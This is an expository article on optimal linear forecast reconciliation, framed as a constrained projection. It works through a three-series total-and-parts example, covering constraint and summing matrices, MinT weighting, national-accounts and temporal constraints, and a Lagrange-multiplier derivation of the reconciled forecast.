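# Optimal linear forecast reconciliation as a constrained projection

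## What forecast reconciliation is

Forecast reconciliation adjusts a set of forecasts so that they satisfy the same linear constraints as the quantities they describe. The most common constraint is a sum. For example, a company's total sales equal the sum of its products' sales, and a country's electricity output equals its renewable output plus the rest. Recorded figures satisfy these constraints at every date, but forecasts made separately for each quantity usually do not. Reconciliation is a systematic way to decide which forecasts to change and by how much.

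A time series is a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales. A base forecast is a list of forecasts, one per series, before any constraint is imposed. A reconciled forecast is that list after it is adjusted to satisfy the constraints. A list is coherent if it satisfies every constraint exactly. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, use the word for detailed forecasts that add up exactly to the forecasts of their totals. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) note in their review, *Forecast Reconciliation*, that the parts of a total can also be periods of time, such as the twelve months of a year, and that the constraints can be any linear constraints, not only sums.

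The smallest interesting case has three series, a total T and its two parts A and B, with T = A + B. Suppose T is a firm's total sales next month and A and B are the sales of its two products. Forecasting each series separately gives 110 for T, 60 for A and 40 for B, so the base forecast is ŷ = (110, 60, 40). Its incoherence, the amount by which it misses the constraint, is 110 − 60 − 40 = 10. Actual sales will satisfy T = A + B, so at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong, but we can't yet tell which.

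### Why separate forecasts fail to add up

The mean of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Sales that are equally likely to be 50 or 70 have a mean of 60. Means add up, so if A has mean 60 and B has mean 40, their total T must have mean 100.

Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, use this fact to explain where incoherence comes from. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the quantity given the information at hand. Forecasters who knew those means and all worked from the same information would therefore produce coherent forecasts. But nobody knows the means. Each forecast may come from a different person or algorithm, and in most published exercises the model for a series uses only that series' own past. The forecaster of T has studied totals and the forecaster of A has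 studied A, so they disagree about what A and B together will do.

The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* gives a simulated example with three products. One has a rising trend, another has a yearly seasonal pattern and the third has no pattern. Both signals are faint in the total, so an automatic procedure picks a flat forecast for it. The product forecasts add up to a rising, seasonal line that doesn't match this flat forecast, even though each model was a reasonable choice for its own series.

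Nguyen and colleagues also prove an exception. If the forecaster fits every series by ordinary least squares on the same predictors, the fitted coefficients satisfy the constraints, and so do the forecasts. Forecasters who choose a different model for each series, as most do and often for good reason, lose that guarantee.

### Why users mind

Different people in an organisation act on different levels of the same data. A bakery needs a forecast for each kind of muffin to plan its baking, but only the total to order flour. A retailer needs forecasts for individual stores to restock them, and one for the distribution centre that supplies them. In the three-series case, a finance department that budgets on T expects revenue from 110 units, while the two product managers plan to make 60 and 40, so the budget includes ten units that nobody plans to produce.

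Economic forecasts have the same problem. Statisticians can compute gross domestic product (GDP) from incomes or from expenditure, and the recorded figures match. In *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides*, Bisaglia, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020) revisit earlier work on 95 Australian quarterly series, in which researchers had made the forecasts coherent within each side separately. This produced two different forecasts of the same GDP, which, they write, could "confuse and annoy the user".

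### Bottom-up and top-down

Coherence alone is easy to achieve. For example, the forecast (0, 0, 0) is coherent because 0 = 0 + 0. The older methods achieve it more sensibly, by forecasting at only one level and deriving the forecasts for all other levels from those.

A bottom-up forecaster predicts the parts and adds them, which here gives (100, 60, 40). A top-down forecaster predicts the total and splits it in fixed proportions. If A's share is 60%, the result is (110, 66, 44). A middle-out forecaster predicts an intermediate level, then adds upwards and splits downwards.

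Top-down forecasting needs a rule for dividing the total into shares, and OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of an online textbook, gives several. Suppose A sold 50 out of 100 in one month and 140 out of 200 in the next. The average of the two monthly shares is (50% + 70%)/2 = 60%. The ratio of average sales is 95/150, or about 63%, because the larger month counts for more. Both rules assume that past shares will persist. A third rule, which tends to work better than these two, takes the shares from forecasts of the parts. If those forecasts are 60 for A and 40 for the rest, A gets 60/(60 + 40) = 60% of the total.

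Bottom-up forecasting loses no detail, and a bad forecast for one product has only a limited effect on the total. But detailed data are noisy, because daily sales of one product in one shop may be mostly zeros, and a seasonal pattern that is clear in the total may be undetectable in each part. Top-down forecasting needs only one main model, fitted to the smoothest series, but it passes any error in the total down to every part. It also misses a shift in demand from A to B unless the forecaster builds that shift into the shares. Even if the original forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors are zero on average, the top-down forecasts generally are not.

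Researchers debated for decades whether top-down or bottom-up forecasting was better. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1960 argument for top-down, because detailed data are error-prone, and replies from the late 1960s that aggregation loses too much information. Most of the empirical comparisons it surveys favour bottom-up, though a 1993 study found neither method uniformly superior.

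The question was arguably too narrow, because both methods discard usable forecasts. The bottom-up method ignores the 110, and the top-down method either ignores the 60 and the 40 or uses only their ratio. Neither accounts for how the series move together. In *Forecast Reconciliation*, the slides that accompany the review, Panagiotelis (2023) adds that neither method works for more general constraints, such as those on GDP, where adding up incomes gives one bottom-up figure and adding up expenditures gives another.

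Reconciliation keeps all the base forecasts and adjusts them together. In the simulated example from *Forecasting hierarchies*, the three approaches had these average errors, ignoring sign, over one year that the models had not seen:

| Method | Trending product | Seasonal product | Patternless product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 178 | 65 | 122 | 340 |
| Top-down | 203 | 150 | 168 | 206 |
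| Optimal reconciliation | 130 | 43 | 104 | 220 |

Reconciliation did best on all three products but slightly worse than top-down on the total. The ranking comes from one simulated data set, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates that the best method overall need not be best on every series.

### Measuring how far to trust each forecast

To use all three numbers at once, the forecaster has to know how reliable each one is. A few statistical terms describe this reliability.

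A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If T turns out to be 104, the forecast of 110 has an error of −6. A forecast is unbiased if its error has mean zero.

The variance of an error is the mean of its squared distance from its mean. An error that is equally likely to be +2 or −2 has mean 0 and variance 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2. It gives the typical size of the error in the original units.

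The covariance of two errors is the mean of the product of their deviations from their means. If the errors of A and B are both +2 or both −2, with equal chances, their covariance is 4. If each error is still +2 or −2 with equal chances, but their signs are independent, the covariance is 0 and the errors are uncorrelated.

A covariance matrix is a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. In the running example the errors have variances 8 for T, 4 for A and 4 for B, and they are uncorrelated, so the matrix is

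```
        T  A  B
   T    8  0  0
   A    0  4  0
   B    0  0  4
```

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Here those entries are the error variances of the three forecasts, so the trace, 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, gives a single score for the whole set.

A covariance matrix is positive definite if every weighted sum of the errors, with weights that are not all zero, has a variance above zero. For example, the error of T minus the errors of A and B has variance 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, because the errors are uncorrelated and the weights 1, −1 and −1 all square to 1. If the forecaster had obtained the forecast for T by adding the forecasts for A and B, the error of T would always equal the sum of their errors. The same weighted sum would then always be zero, so the matrix would not be positive definite.

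The outcomes cancel in that weighted sum because T = A + B, leaving the incoherence with its sign reversed. If the base forecasts are unbiased and have these variances, their incoherence has mean 0 and standard deviation 4. An incoherence of 10 is then 2.5 standard deviations from zero, which is large but not impossible.

With these variances, the optimal reconciled forecast is ỹ = (105, 62.5, 42.5), which is coherent because 62.5 + 42.5 = 105. The total falls by 5 and each part rises by 2.5, so the least reliable forecast moves the most. Panagiotelis describes the reconciled forecast of A as an average of two forecasts, the direct one, 60, and the indirect one implied by the others, 110 − 40 = 70. Here the direct forecast gets three quarters of the weight, which gives 62.5. Different variances would give different weights and so a different answer, which is why much of the practical difficulty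 lies in estimating the variances.

### From national accounts to forecasts

The method predates its use in forecasting. Economists who compile national accounts estimate production, income and spending from separate sources, and the entries should balance but seldom do. To address this, Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, attached a measure of precision to each component. Bisaglia and colleagues credit them with the classical least-squares adjustment that forecasters now use. Stone was still working on the theme in his Nobel lecture, *The Accounts of Society* (1984). In 1978 R. P. Byron summarised Stone's approach and recast it as a constrained optimisation problem, which is to find the set of balanced figures closest to the original estimates.

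Hyndman and colleagues, whose article appeared in its final form in 2011, brought the problem to forecasting by another route, as a regression. They treat the base forecasts as noisy observations of the unknown means of the bottom-level series. In the example, with a and b for the means of A and B, there are three observations and two unknowns:

110 = a + b + noise
60 = a + noise
40 = b + noise

Least squares finds the a and b that fit best, and the reconciled total is their sum. The ideal fit would weight the equations using the covariance matrix of the noise. Hyndman and colleagues assumed that the noise is nearly coherent and showed that the weights are then unnecessary, so ordinary least squares can be used.

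Wickramasuriya and colleagues found that, in practice, nobody can estimate the covariance matrix that the general version of this scheme requires. They replaced it with the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors and, assuming unbiased base forecasts, chose the reconciled forecasts that minimise the sum of the error variances. That sum is a trace, so the method is called minimum trace, or MinT. Its solution matches the adjustment formula that national accountants had started with some 75 years earlier.

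Nguyen and colleagues stress that nobody will ever observe the true components of national income, whereas next month's sales will be known next month, usually without measurement error. Forecasters can therefore compare past forecasts with outcomes, estimate the covariance matrix from the errors, and test whether reconciliation helped, while accountants can only judge how precise each entry is.

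Such tests have mostly been encouraging. On the Australian GDP data, Bisaglia and colleagues found that reconciliation improved accuracy over the base forecasts, except with ordinary least squares for the most detailed series two to four quarters ahead. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) reports that the wider evidence consistently favours MinT and its extensions over bottom-up and top-down. Nguyen and colleagues accept the gains but question the usual explanation. They note that most of these studies combine forecasts built from different information, so part of the gain may come from pooling that information, which the studies cannot separate from the effect of the constraint.

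### The order of the work

Reconciling a set of forecasts, and knowing why the result deserves trust, takes these steps:

1. Write every constraint as a row of a matrix, so that one short equation covers them all.
2. Find the coherent forecast closest to the base forecast, with Lagrange multipliers to enforce the constraints. This gives the formula behind (105, 62.5, 42.5).
3. Prove that the formula keeps unbiased forecasts unbiased.
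4. Prove that no other linear combination with that property has smaller error variances.
5. Choose the weights, which in practice means estimating a covariance matrix from past errors.
6. Compute the reconciled forecast and check it.
7. Correct for bias, if the base forecasts turn out to have any.

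## Writing the constraints as a matrix

Any linear constraint can take the form "a weighted sum of the series equals a fixed number", and for most constraints the number is zero. With the series in the order (T, A, B), the constraint T = A + B becomes T − A − B = 0. Its weights make up the constraint matrix, which here has a single row:

C = (1, −1, −1)

Multiplying a row by a list of figures means multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. For the base forecast this gives 110 − 60 − 40 = 10, which is the incoherence, and for any outcome it gives 0. With n series and p constraints, C has p rows and n columns, and the single equation Cy = 0 expresses all the constraints.

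The same constraint has a second form. Pick any values for A and B, and T follows. Call A and B the free series and put them in a short list b. Each of the three series is then a weighted sum of the free ones, and the weights form the summing matrix S:

```
        A  B
   T    1  1
   A    1  0
   B    0  1
```

The equation is now y = Sb. Much of the forecasting literature starts from this form because the hierarchy is easy to see in S. When the constraints are more general, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, prefer to start from Cy = 0, which doesn't require choosing the free series in advance. Both forms lead to the same reconciled forecasts.

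### A hierarchy with seven series

Suppose the firm sells both products in two regions. A1 is sales of product A in region 1, and so on, which gives one total, two groups and four parts. There are three constraints: T is the sum of all four parts, A = A1 + A2, and B = B1 + B2. The matrix C has a row for each:

```
             T  A  B  A1 A2 B1 B2
   total     1  0  0  -1 -1 -1 -1
   group A   0  1  0  -1 -1  0  0
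   group B   0  0  1   0  0 -1 -1
```

The four parts are the free series, so S has seven rows and four columns:

```
        A1 A2 B1 B2
   T    1  1  1  1
   A    1  1  0  0
   B    0  0  1  1
   A1   1  0  0  0
   A2   0  1  0  0
   B1   0  0  1  0
   B2   0  0  0  1
```

The two matrices are consistent if CS = 0, meaning that every row of C times every column of S gives zero. For example, the first row of C has 1 for T and −1 for A1, and the column of S for A1 has 1 in both places, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The column also has a 1 for A, but the row has a 0 there. The other eleven products are zero too.

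In this layout, each matrix can be read off the other. The top three rows of S form a block L that builds the constrained series from the free ones. The first three columns of C are an identity matrix I, and the rest of C is −L. When C has a different form, its columns can be split into a square block C₁ for the constrained series and a block C₂ for the free ones. If C₁ is invertible, L = −C₁⁻¹C₂.

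Neither matrix is unique. Subtracting the second and third rows of C from the first gives (1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is T = A + B, and this new row can replace the first without changing which vectors are coherent. The free series can change too. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) writes the three-series case with the total and one part as free series, so the other part is a difference, B = T − A. It also gives a test, in which a proposed set of free series is valid if the rows of S for those series form an invertible matrix. In the seven-series case, T, A, A1 and B1 pass, but T, A, B and A1 fail because the row for T is the sum of the rows for A and B.

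### The coherent subspace

The coherent subspace is the set of all coherent vectors. It is a subspace because adding two coherent vectors, or multiplying one by a number, gives another coherent vector. For the three series here, it is a plane through the origin. Every vector in the plane is a combination of the columns of S, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). For example, (100, 60, 40) is 60 times the first column plus 40 times the second. The base forecast (110, 60, 40) lies off the plane because 60 + 40 is 100, not 110.

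The dimension of the subspace is the number of values that can be chosen freely before the constraints determine the rest. Rows are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with p independent rows also has p independent columns. The block C₁ formed by those columns has an inverse, so the series in them can serve as the constrained ones, and the constraints determine their values uniquely from any values of the other n − p series. The dimension is therefore n − p, which is 3 − 1 = 2 in the running example and 7 − 3 = 4 in the larger hierarchy.

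The conditions Cy = 0 and y = Sb describe the same set of vectors y. If y = Sb, then Cy = CSb = 0. Conversely, the n − p columns of S are coherent and linearly independent, so they span the coherent subspace, which has dimension n − p.

### Constraints with no natural bottom level

In a simple hierarchy the most detailed series are the obvious free ones. National accounts don't work like that. A toy set of accounts, with the structure of an example in Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, has seven series and three constraints:

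- GDP = wages + profits + taxes
- factor income = wages + profits
- GDP = private spending + public spending

Five series sit at the bottom: wages, profits, taxes and the two kinds of spending. But the coherent subspace has dimension 7 − 3 = 4, so one of the five can't be free. Incomes and spending must reach the same GDP, and once four of the five are known the fifth follows. If profits, taxes and the two kinds of spending are free, the other three are

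- GDP = private + public
- factor income = private + public − taxes
- wages = private + public − profits − taxes

S now contains entries of −1, and wages are a derived series even though a chart of the accounts would put them at the bottom. For example, if private spending is 70, public spending 30, taxes 10 and profits 35, then GDP is 70 + 30 = 100, factor income is 100 − 10 = 90, and wages are 90 − 35 = 55.

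The Australian accounts that Bisaglia and colleagues used have the same structure on a larger scale. Their C has 33 rows and 95 columns. One row sets GDP equal to the sum of 10 detailed incomes, another sets it equal to the sum of 53 detailed expenditures, and the other 31 define subtotals. Of the 63 detailed series, only 95 − 33 = 62 can vary freely. Reconciling the income and expenditure sides separately treats GDP as two unrelated series, which gives 96 series in all and one extra free dimension, so the two GDP forecasts can differ.

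Imposing all 33 constraints together also seems to improve accuracy. When Girolimetto and Di Fonzo weighted each series by its own error variance, joint reconciliation gave the best GDP forecast at every horizon they tried. Four quarters ahead, it cut the mean squared error by 13.2% relative to the base forecast, compared with 11.8% using only the expenditure side and 9.3% using only the income side. When the weights also used the estimated covariances, the income side alone did slightly better than joint reconciliation for the first two quarters.

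### Finding redundant rows

It is easy to write down too many constraints. Add the regional totals R1 = A1 + B1 and R2 = A2 + B2 to the seven-series hierarchy, and the result is a two-by-two table of products and regions with its margins. It has nine series and six obvious constraints:

1. A − A1 − A2 = 0
2. B − B1 − B2 = 0
3. R1 − A1 − B1 = 0
4. R2 − A2 − B2 = 0
5. T − A − B = 0
6. T − R1 − R2 = 0

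Rows 1, 2 and 5 add up to T − A1 − A2 − B1 − B2, and so do rows 3, 4 and 6. Each row therefore follows from the other five, so p is 5 and the coherent subspace has dimension 9 − 5 = 4, one for each cell of the table.

A redundant row doesn't change the constraints, but it prevents us from computing the reconciliation formula, which needs the inverse of CWC′, where C′ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. Let z = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1). Weighting the six rows of C by z and adding them gives zero, so C′z = 0 and therefore CWC′z = 0. Since z is not zero, CWC′ has no inverse, whatever W is. Dropping any one of the six rows fixes this, because the remaining five are independent and CWC′ is then invertible for any positive definite W.

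Few people would spot such a dependence by eye in a table with hundreds of margins, but row reduction finds it mechanically. It subtracts multiples of the rows from one another until each row either is all zeros or starts with a 1 in a column where every other row has a 0. The all-zero rows are redundant and can be deleted. The columns with the leading 1s mark a valid set of constrained series and the remaining columns mark the free ones, so the calculation gives both a C without redundant rows and a matching S. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also describe a version based on the QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation and a triangular matrix. They used it for euro-area GDP split by income, expenditure, output and 19 countries, where an independent set of rows was hard to write by hand.

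Row reduction does not remove duplicate series. If the firm sold product B in region 1 only, B and B1 would be the same series. The row B − B1 = 0 is independent of the others, but if both have the same forecast, their errors are identical and the error covariance matrix is not positive definite. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020), in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, advise building the matrices so that such a series appears only once.

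### Constraints across time

A year's sales equal the sum of its four quarters' sales, so forecasts of one series at different frequencies must also add up. Quarterly data give one annual value, two half-yearly values and four quarterly values for each year. These have the same constraints as the seven-series hierarchy, with the year in place of T, the half-years in place of A and B, and the quarters in place of the parts, so the C and S above need only new labels.

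Monthly data have no such tree. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto aggregate over every period that divides the year evenly, so besides the 12 months there are six two-month periods, four quarters, three four-month periods, two half-years and the year. The half-years don't split into whole four-month periods, so no single tree includes them all. A matrix can still represent the constraints, with 16 rows, one for each aggregate, and 28 columns.

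The two kinds of constraint can hold at once. In the running example with quarterly data, there are three series with seven values each, or 21 values in total. Requiring T = A + B in all seven periods gives seven constraints, and requiring each series to add up over time gives nine more. Only the eight quarterly values of A and B are free, so 21 − 8 = 13 of the 16 constraints are independent. The other three, T = A + B for the year and for each half-year, are redundant because they follow from the rest.

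### Non-zero right-hand sides and fixed forecasts

Some constraints have a nonzero right-hand side. Suppose the firm has also contracted to deliver 8 units of a third product next month, and T includes them. Then T − A − B = 8, or in general Cy = c. The coherent vectors still form a plane, but it no longer passes through the origin. We can return to the earlier case by subtracting any vector that satisfies the constraint, such as (8, 0, 0), from the forecast vector, then adding it back after reconciling. The structural form becomes y = (8, 0, 0) + Sb.

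The incoherence is now 110 − 60 − 40 − 8 = 2 instead of 10. In the original example, the optimal adjustment subtracted half of the incoherence from the total and added a quarter of it to each part. The same shares give (109, 60.5, 40.5), which is coherent because 60.5 + 40.5 + 8 = 109.

A non-zero right-hand side can also hold a forecast fixed. A finance department may already have committed to a total of 110, or an expert may have adjusted one number by hand using information the models don't have. Adding the row (1, 0, 0) with right-hand side 110 gives two constraints, T − A − B = 0 and T = 110. The parts must then rise by 10 in total to remove the incoherence. Because their errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, each part rises by 5, giving (110, 65, 45). Top-down forecasting also keeps the total, but its result, (110, 66, 44), doesn't take the error variances into account.

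Zhang and colleagues use the term "immutable" for forecasts that must keep their base values, and they allow several at once, from different levels of a hierarchy. Series can be fixed together if they all belong to some valid set of free series. For example, T and A can both keep their base values of 110 and 60, which forces B to 50. B's base value is 40, so all three can't be fixed, because 60 + 40 is not 110.

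Fixing a forecast reduces the accuracy gained from reconciliation. With the total fixed, the reconciled A is (110 + 60 − 40)/2. The three base forecasts in this formula have error variances 8, 4 and 4, so the variance of the reconciled A's error is 16/4 = 4, the same as for its base forecast. The same holds for B. The three variances therefore still add up to 16, whereas the unrestricted optimal adjustment reduces the sum to 10. Fixing the total may be worthwhile if its forecast contains information that the error variances miss, but otherwise it probably isn't.

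### When past data break the constraint

So far every outcome has satisfied the constraints exactly, which is true of some data by construction but false of others. *When Rigidity Hurts* (2023) measured how far recorded values departed from their stated hierarchy in five data sets. On the paper's measure, the deviation was exactly zero in the tourism, labour and Wikipedia data, but averaged 3.37 in data on flu symptoms and 2.44 in a Facebook survey.

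Suppose the firm's recorded total exceeds A + B by 4 on average, because some sales enter the ledger without a product code. Unbiased base forecasts will then have an average incoherence of 4. Imposing T = A + B removes this gap as if it were forecast error. On average, this lowers the total by 2 and raises each part by 1, so all three forecasts become biased. If the gap varies but averages zero, the adjustment introduces no bias, but it still removes a real difference that will appear in next month's records.

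If the gap comes from mistakes in the records, correcting them removes it. A constant gap goes on the right-hand side, as with the 8 units above. A gap that varies becomes a series D of its own, forecast along with the others, so that T − A − B − D = 0 holds by definition.

The United States has an official series of this kind. Gross domestic product and gross domestic income should be equal in principle, but statisticians estimate them from different and imperfect data, and the government publishes the difference as the statistical discrepancy. The Cleveland Fed's *The Discrepancy Between Expenditure- and Income-Side Estimates of US Output* (2023) reports that the discrepancy does not materially shrink on average as more data arrive. Grimm's *The Statistical Discrepancy* found that few components of the accounts help explain it, and those only weakly. Forecasting it as zero will usually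 be wrong, though modeling it may not be much more accurate.

Another option is to penalise incoherence without forbidding it, as *When Rigidity Hurts* does. On the most detailed series, its method beat the best rival methods by 7% for the Wikipedia data and by 100% for the Facebook survey. The hierarchy holds only loosely in the Facebook survey, so a larger gain there would be expected if strict constraints were harmful, though the methods also differ in other ways.

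### Constraints that are not linear

A mortality rate is deaths divided by population, and no matrix C can express that. Taking logarithms makes the relationship linear: log rate = log deaths − log population. But as Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, this fails when regional deaths must also add up to national deaths, because sums are not linear in logarithms.

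They replace Cy = 0 with g(y) = 0, where g is one or more continuous functions, and find the point closest to the base forecast that satisfies this constraint. The coherent vectors then form a curved surface, which they call the coherent manifold. In *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, Biswas, Zambon and colleagues (2026) similarly replace S with a function that builds every series from the free ones. The choice of free series is still open, since the rate can be computed from deaths and population, or deaths from population and the rate.

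When the constraints are nonlinear, linear reconciliation is still used as a step in the calculation. *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) describes an algorithm that replaces the surface near the current point with a flat approximation, solves that linear problem, moves to the answer and repeats. A single matrix M no longer works for every base forecast, so each new forecast needs its own search. On some surfaces a nearest point may not exist, or there may be several.

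Nonlinear constraints also weaken the statistical guarantees. Girolimetto and colleagues note that nobody can prove in general that unbiased forecasts stay unbiased after reconciliation. Part of the reason is that even ideal forecasts, the means of the series, need not satisfy a nonlinear constraint. When T = A + B, the means of A and B add up to the mean of T, but the mean of a square generally differs from the square of the mean. For example, if x is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the mean of x is 2 and the mean of x² is 5, not 4.

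Nespoli and colleagues use this parabola to show that the best separate forecasts systematically fall on the side of the curve where their theorems can't guarantee an improvement. In the numerical case, reconciliation moves the forecast from (2, 5) to the nearest point on the curve, about (2.22, 4.95), and increases the error. The squared error summed over both series is 17 for the base forecast whichever outcome occurs. For the reconciled forecast it is 17.10 if x is 1 and 17.01 if x is 3. The increase is small, but no gain in accuracy offsets it, because the pair of means already has the lowest expected squared error.

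The non-linear method has helped on real data, where base forecasts are not ideal. Girolimetto and colleagues applied it to male mortality in the United States from 1969 to 2019. One year ahead, reconciliation cut the typical error of the base forecasts of the rates by 52%. Most of that gain came from computing the rates as ratios, since simply dividing forecast deaths by forecast population cut the error by 50%. Reconciliation's advantage over simple division grew at longer horizons.

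## Deriving the reconciled forecast with Lagrange multipliers

Infinitely many forecasts satisfy T = A + B. Reconciliation chooses the one nearest to the base forecast, and the weighting matrix W defines what "nearest" means. In the running example W is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors, with variances 8, 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weighted distance from the base forecast (110, 60, 40) to a candidate (T, A, B) is then

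(T − 110)²/8 + (A − 60)²/4 + (B − 40)²/4

Dividing by the variances gives less weight to changes in unreliable forecasts. For example, moving T by 4 adds 16/8 = 2 to the sum, while moving A by 4 adds 16/4 = 4. The distance is the square root of this sum, but we minimize the sum itself because it is smallest at the same point and easier to work with.

By this measure, the bottom-up forecast (100, 60, 40) is 100/8 = 12.5 away from the base forecast, and the top-down forecast (110, 66, 44) is 36/4 + 16/4 = 13 away. The forecast (105, 62.5, 42.5) is 25/8 + 6.25/4 + 6.25/4 = 6.25 away, and no coherent forecast is closer.

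To find this point for any set of linear constraints, minimise

½(y − ŷ)′W⁻¹(y − ŷ) subject to Cy = 0

W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. If W is diagonal with entries 8, 4 and 4, then W⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The ½ cancels a factor of 2 later and doesn't change where the minimum is. The derivation requires W to be symmetric and positive definite and the rows of C to be linearly independent, but W doesn't have to be a covariance matrix.

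### The two conditions

Without the constraint the nearest point to ŷ would be ŷ itself. With it, the usual rule of setting every slope to zero no longer works, because the distance only has to stop falling in directions that stay inside the coherent subspace. The standard remedy is to multiply each constraint by an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the quantity being minimised. With p constraints the multipliers form a list λ of p numbers, and the new function, the Lagrangian, is

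L(y, λ) = ½(y − ŷ)′W⁻¹(y − ŷ) + λ′Cy

Setting its slopes with respect to y to zero gives the first condition:

W⁻¹(y − ŷ) + C′λ = 0

The first term is the gradient of the quadratic part and takes this form because W⁻¹ is symmetric. The second term, C′λ, is the gradient of λ′Cy, which is linear in y. Setting the gradient with respect to λ to zero gives the second condition, which is the constraint Cy = 0.

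The first condition implies that, to first order, no small step that keeps the forecast coherent brings it closer to ŷ. Such a step d satisfies Cd = 0 and changes half the squared weighted distance at the rate d′W⁻¹(y − ŷ). By the first condition, this rate equals −d′C′λ = −(Cd)′λ = 0.

### Solving them

Multiplying the first condition by W and rearranging gives

y = ŷ − WC′λ

Multiplying this by C, and using Cy = 0, gives

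CWC′λ = Cŷ

The next step divides by CWC′, a square matrix with p rows, so it must have an inverse. Take any list z of p numbers that are not all zero. Then z′CWC′z = (C′z)′W(C′z). The list C′z is not zero, because the rows of C are independent, so the expression is positive, because W is positive definite. It follows that CWC′z is never zero for a non-zero z, and a square matrix with that property has an inverse. Therefore

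λ = (CWC′)⁻¹Cŷ

ỹ = ŷ − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹Cŷ

In the running example, C = (1, −1, −1), so WC′ = (8, −4, −4) and CWC′ = 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. The incoherence Cŷ is 10, so λ = 10/16 = 0.625. The adjustment WC′λ is (5, −2.5, −2.5), and subtracting it from ŷ = (110, 60, 40) gives the reconciled forecast (105, 62.5, 42.5).

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto solve both conditions at once, as one system of linear equations with y and λ as the unknowns. For the example it has four equations:

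```
   T/8       + λ  =  13.75
   A/4       - λ  =  15
   B/4       - λ  =  10
   T - A - B      =  0
```

The first three equations are the first condition with the known numbers moved to the right-hand side, so 13.75 is 110/8. Substituting 105, 62.5, 42.5 and 0.625 into the equations confirms the answer.

### Why there is exactly one answer

A point where the slopes vanish need not be a minimum, so one more step is necessary. Let y be any coherent vector and write d for y − ỹ. Both vectors are coherent, so Cd = 0. Expanding the weighted distance from ŷ to y gives

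(y − ŷ)′W⁻¹(y − ŷ) = (ỹ − ŷ)′W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ) + d′W⁻¹d + 2d′W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ)

The last term is zero, because W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ) = −C′λ and Cd = 0. The term d′W⁻¹d is positive unless d is zero. Every other coherent vector is therefore farther from ŷ than ỹ is, by its own weighted distance from ỹ. The bottom-up forecast, for example, differs from the optimum by (−5, −2.5, −2.5), a weighted distance of 6.25. The optimum is also 6.25 from ŷ, and the two distances add up to the 12.5 computed above.

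### What the multipliers measure

The multiplier λ is the initial rate at which the minimum of the objective, half the weighted distance, falls as the constraint T = A + B is relaxed. If the three forecasts could miss the constraint by one unit, so that T − A − B = 1, the minimum would fall from 10²/32 = 3.125 to 9²/32 = 2.53. This drop of 0.59 is slightly less than λ = 0.625 because the rate declines as the allowed gap grows. The rate reaches zero when the constraint permits the full gap of 10 and the base forecast needs no change.

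The price of a constraint can be high even if the base forecast satisfies it. In the case where a finance department has committed to a total of 110, the constraints are T − A − B = 0 and T = 110. The base forecast misses the first by 10 and meets the second exactly. The equations for the two multipliers are

16λ₁ + 8λ₂ = 10
8λ₁ + 8λ₂ = 0

which give λ₁ = 1.25 and λ₂ = −1.25. Closing the gap would lower the total by 8 × 1.25 = 10, and the second multiplier raises it by the same amount. The parts each rise by 4 × 1.25 = 5, to give (110, 65, 45). Here λ₂ is the price of the commitment. If the department accepted 109 instead, the smallest objective would fall from 6.25 to 5.125, a saving close to 1.25.

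Girolimetto and colleagues interpret the multipliers geometrically. Each column of WC′ is a direction in which the base forecast can move, and the corresponding multiplier sets how far it moves in that direction. Their multipliers have the opposite sign from those above because they subtract the constraint term in the Lagrangian instead of adding it.

### Who absorbs the adjustment

The adjustment is WC′λ. With one constraint, λ is a single number, so WC′ alone determines how the incoherence is divided among the series. In the example, WC′ = (8, −4, −4), so T changes by 8/16 of the incoherence, and A and B each change by 4/16 in the opposite direction.

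Call a forecast minus its outcome the overshoot. If W is the covariance matrix of the errors, these shares come from regressing each overshoot on the incoherence. Outcomes are coherent, so the incoherence equals T's overshoot minus the overshoots of A and B. The entries of WC′ are the covariances between each overshoot and the incoherence, and CWC′ is the variance of the incoherence, so 8/16 is the regression slope for T. When the incoherence is 10, the best linear estimate is that T is 5 too high and A and B are each 2.5 too low, and the formula removes these estimated errors.

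For a total with any number of parts, if W is diagonal, each series' share is its diagonal entry of W divided by the sum of the diagonal entries. *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts* (van Erven and Cugliari, 2015) derives the same formula from a different starting point. Only the ratios between the variances matter, so variances of 2, 1 and 1 give the same forecasts as 8, 4 and 4.

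OLS reconciliation sets W equal to the identity matrix I and adjusts every series by an equal share of the gap. In the example, λ is 10/3 and the reconciled forecast is (106.67, 63.33, 43.33). Equal shares can be a poor choice in a wide hierarchy. For a firm with 99 products and one total, OLS would close only 1% of the gap by adjusting the total and the other 99% by adjusting the products, however good the forecast for the total was.

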